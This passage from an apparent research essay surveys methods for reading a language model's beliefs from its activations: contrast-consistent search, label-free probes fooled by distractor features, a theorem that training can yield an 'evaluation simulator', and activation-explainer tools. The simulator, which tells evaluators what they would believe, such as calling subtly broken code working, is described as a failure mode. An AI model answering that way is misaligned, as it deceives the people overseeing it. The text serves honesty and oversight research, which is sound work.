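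CCS needs only a little coherence, since it compares a claim with its negation and never with other claims or wordings. But it needs a shared readout, because one direction has to work for every question in the training set.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for their bias towards particular words, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and his co-authors also began prompts with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's answers got worse but its internal signal did not, as we would expect if the model had a single store of beliefs that its output didn't always match.

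### Other features that pass the consistency test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an odd number of words, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, and the same is true for any other yes/no property of a question. This probe would correctly answer "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?", which has three words, but wrongly answer "No" to "Is Paris in France?", which has four.

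The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A linear probe can learn the word-count rule only if the activations contain a suitable combination of word count and final word. Farquhar and his co-authors therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In the first experiment, the methods classified film reviews as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. These probes differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights.

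In the next experiment, the prompt included a character's opinion, again chosen at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The label-free methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the review, but less prominently than Alice's opinion.

Farquhar and his co-authors caution that the probes may only have detected whether the last word matched the word in Alice's statement, rather than what Alice believed. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, so her opinion was the natural way to complete the text. The probes could therefore have been tracking the expected answer, as probes trained only on allies did in the game with a secret bit.

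A third experiment avoids the matching words. Alice's earlier answers in the prompt were correct except when a text was about a company, where she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give about companies but still did well on other topics. The rest mostly gave the right answer. The model and texts were the same for every probe, so two consistent sets of answers could be read from the same activations.

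*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption behind these failures. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their endings, and in effect assumes that knowledge is the next most prominent. Mixing contexts can make this assumption false. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 54% of the gap between their reference probes, compared with 75% for the best method with labels. When they trained it on all the questions from both characters, it recovered 15%.

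Stricter consistency tests might rule out word counts and bananas. They probably wouldn't rule out other people's beliefs, as Farquhar and his co-authors argue, because a simulated person's beliefs would be roughly consistent too. Representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. So finding a coherent set of beliefs in the model wouldn't show whose beliefs they were.

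### A coherent agent that answers dishonestly

Even an AI with perfectly unified beliefs might not report them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this for training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. They represent all the agent's beliefs as one causal model, which includes the relevant facts, how they affect each other, and how probable they are. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same facts and understand questions in the same way.

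An answer is honest, on their definition, if it is the one the agent considers most probable:

honest answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the agent observes)

Here Y is the fact in question and P comes from the agent's own model. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee repeats a mistaken call by a linesman he has good reason to trust.

During training, an evaluator rewards the agent for answers that match the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues compare the honest agent with an evaluation simulator, a version of the human simulator that copies any evaluator, human or not.

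Suppose the agent has to say whether code works, and an engineer checks its answers. If the engineer predictably misses one kind of bug that appears in 2% of the training examples, an agent that always recognises the bugs and reports them honestly earns 98% of the possible reward, while the simulator earns 100%. This is the idea behind their first theorem on the problem. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximises its reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.

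The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. The honest agent and the simulator then give the same answers and earn the same reward on every training example. Suppose that after training they are given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Both agents might be 95% sure that the code is broken. The honest agent reports this, while the simulator says that the code works, because the engineer would think so. If the training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce either one.

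The two agents can have identical beliefs, so making a model's beliefs more coherent would not remove the problem. The theorem doesn't show how often training would produce the simulator. Real training methods favour some successful agents over others, and one method might happen to favour honesty. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model. Christiano and his co-authors had considered several, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow, in the hope that translating the AI's knowledge is easier than simulating a person, but they found possible cases in which each penalty would fail.

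Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide feedback during training. But if researchers train such a tool only on cases where people know the answer, the same ambiguity can arise in the tool.

### Tools that put activations into words

Newer tools can describe in ordinary language what an activation represents, which makes them closer than linear probes to the reporter that Christiano and his co-authors imagined. Friedl and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Karvonen and colleagues on one such tool, activation oracles, which are language models trained as general-purpose explainers of activations.

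An explainer of this kind could need less unity than a probe. It doesn't require truth to lie along one direction, because it can learn that a model encodes geography in one way and arithmetic in another. In principle, people could also ask it whose belief an activation represents, such as the user's, the assistant's or a character's. But its training would have to cover the formats it is later used on, or at least generalize to them.

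A fluent explanation may also draw on the explainer's own knowledge or guesses. An explainer that already knows that Paris is in France can say so without reading anything in the activation, or it can use a few hints about the topic to guess what the other model would probably think. Better tests would use facts that the explainer can't know and claims that the other model gets wrong. A model trained to treat a false claim as true would be a good subject, because an explainer that relied on its own knowledge would report the truth instead.

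Mallen and colleagues also tested a way to detect unusual processing without trying to read the answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case was from that normal pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without using any examples of Bob's behaviour. The method may be especially useful for a divided model, because it doesn't require knowing which part holds the belief. However, the name "Bob" in the prompt could account for some of the difference, and flagging a case as unusual doesn't show what the true answer is.

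The table compares the unity that each method needs.

| Method | Unity it needs | What it may report instead of the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in several wordings | A single belief state across the wordings, and honest answers | A consistent lie or a character's opinion |
| Rewarding answers that an evaluator accepts | Beliefs stable enough to report, though even perfect unity doesn't guarantee honesty | What the evaluator would believe |
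| Linear probe trained with labels | A shared readout between the training cases and later ones | What the labellers would accept, or the expected answer |
| Contrast-consistent search | A shared readout, and opposite verdicts on a claim and its negation | Any prominent feature that passes the same test |
| Separate reporter for each question | A stable format for that question only | What a person would conclude |
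| Checking a reporter's answers across inputs | Verdicts that fit together across similar situations | A false story that passes the checks |
| Translating activations into text | A verdict present in the activations, in formats that the tool has learned to read | The tool's own knowledge or a plausible guess |
| Detecting unusual processing | Similar processing across trusted cases, but no single belief | Nothing about the claim itself, and possibly an alarm about a harmless change |
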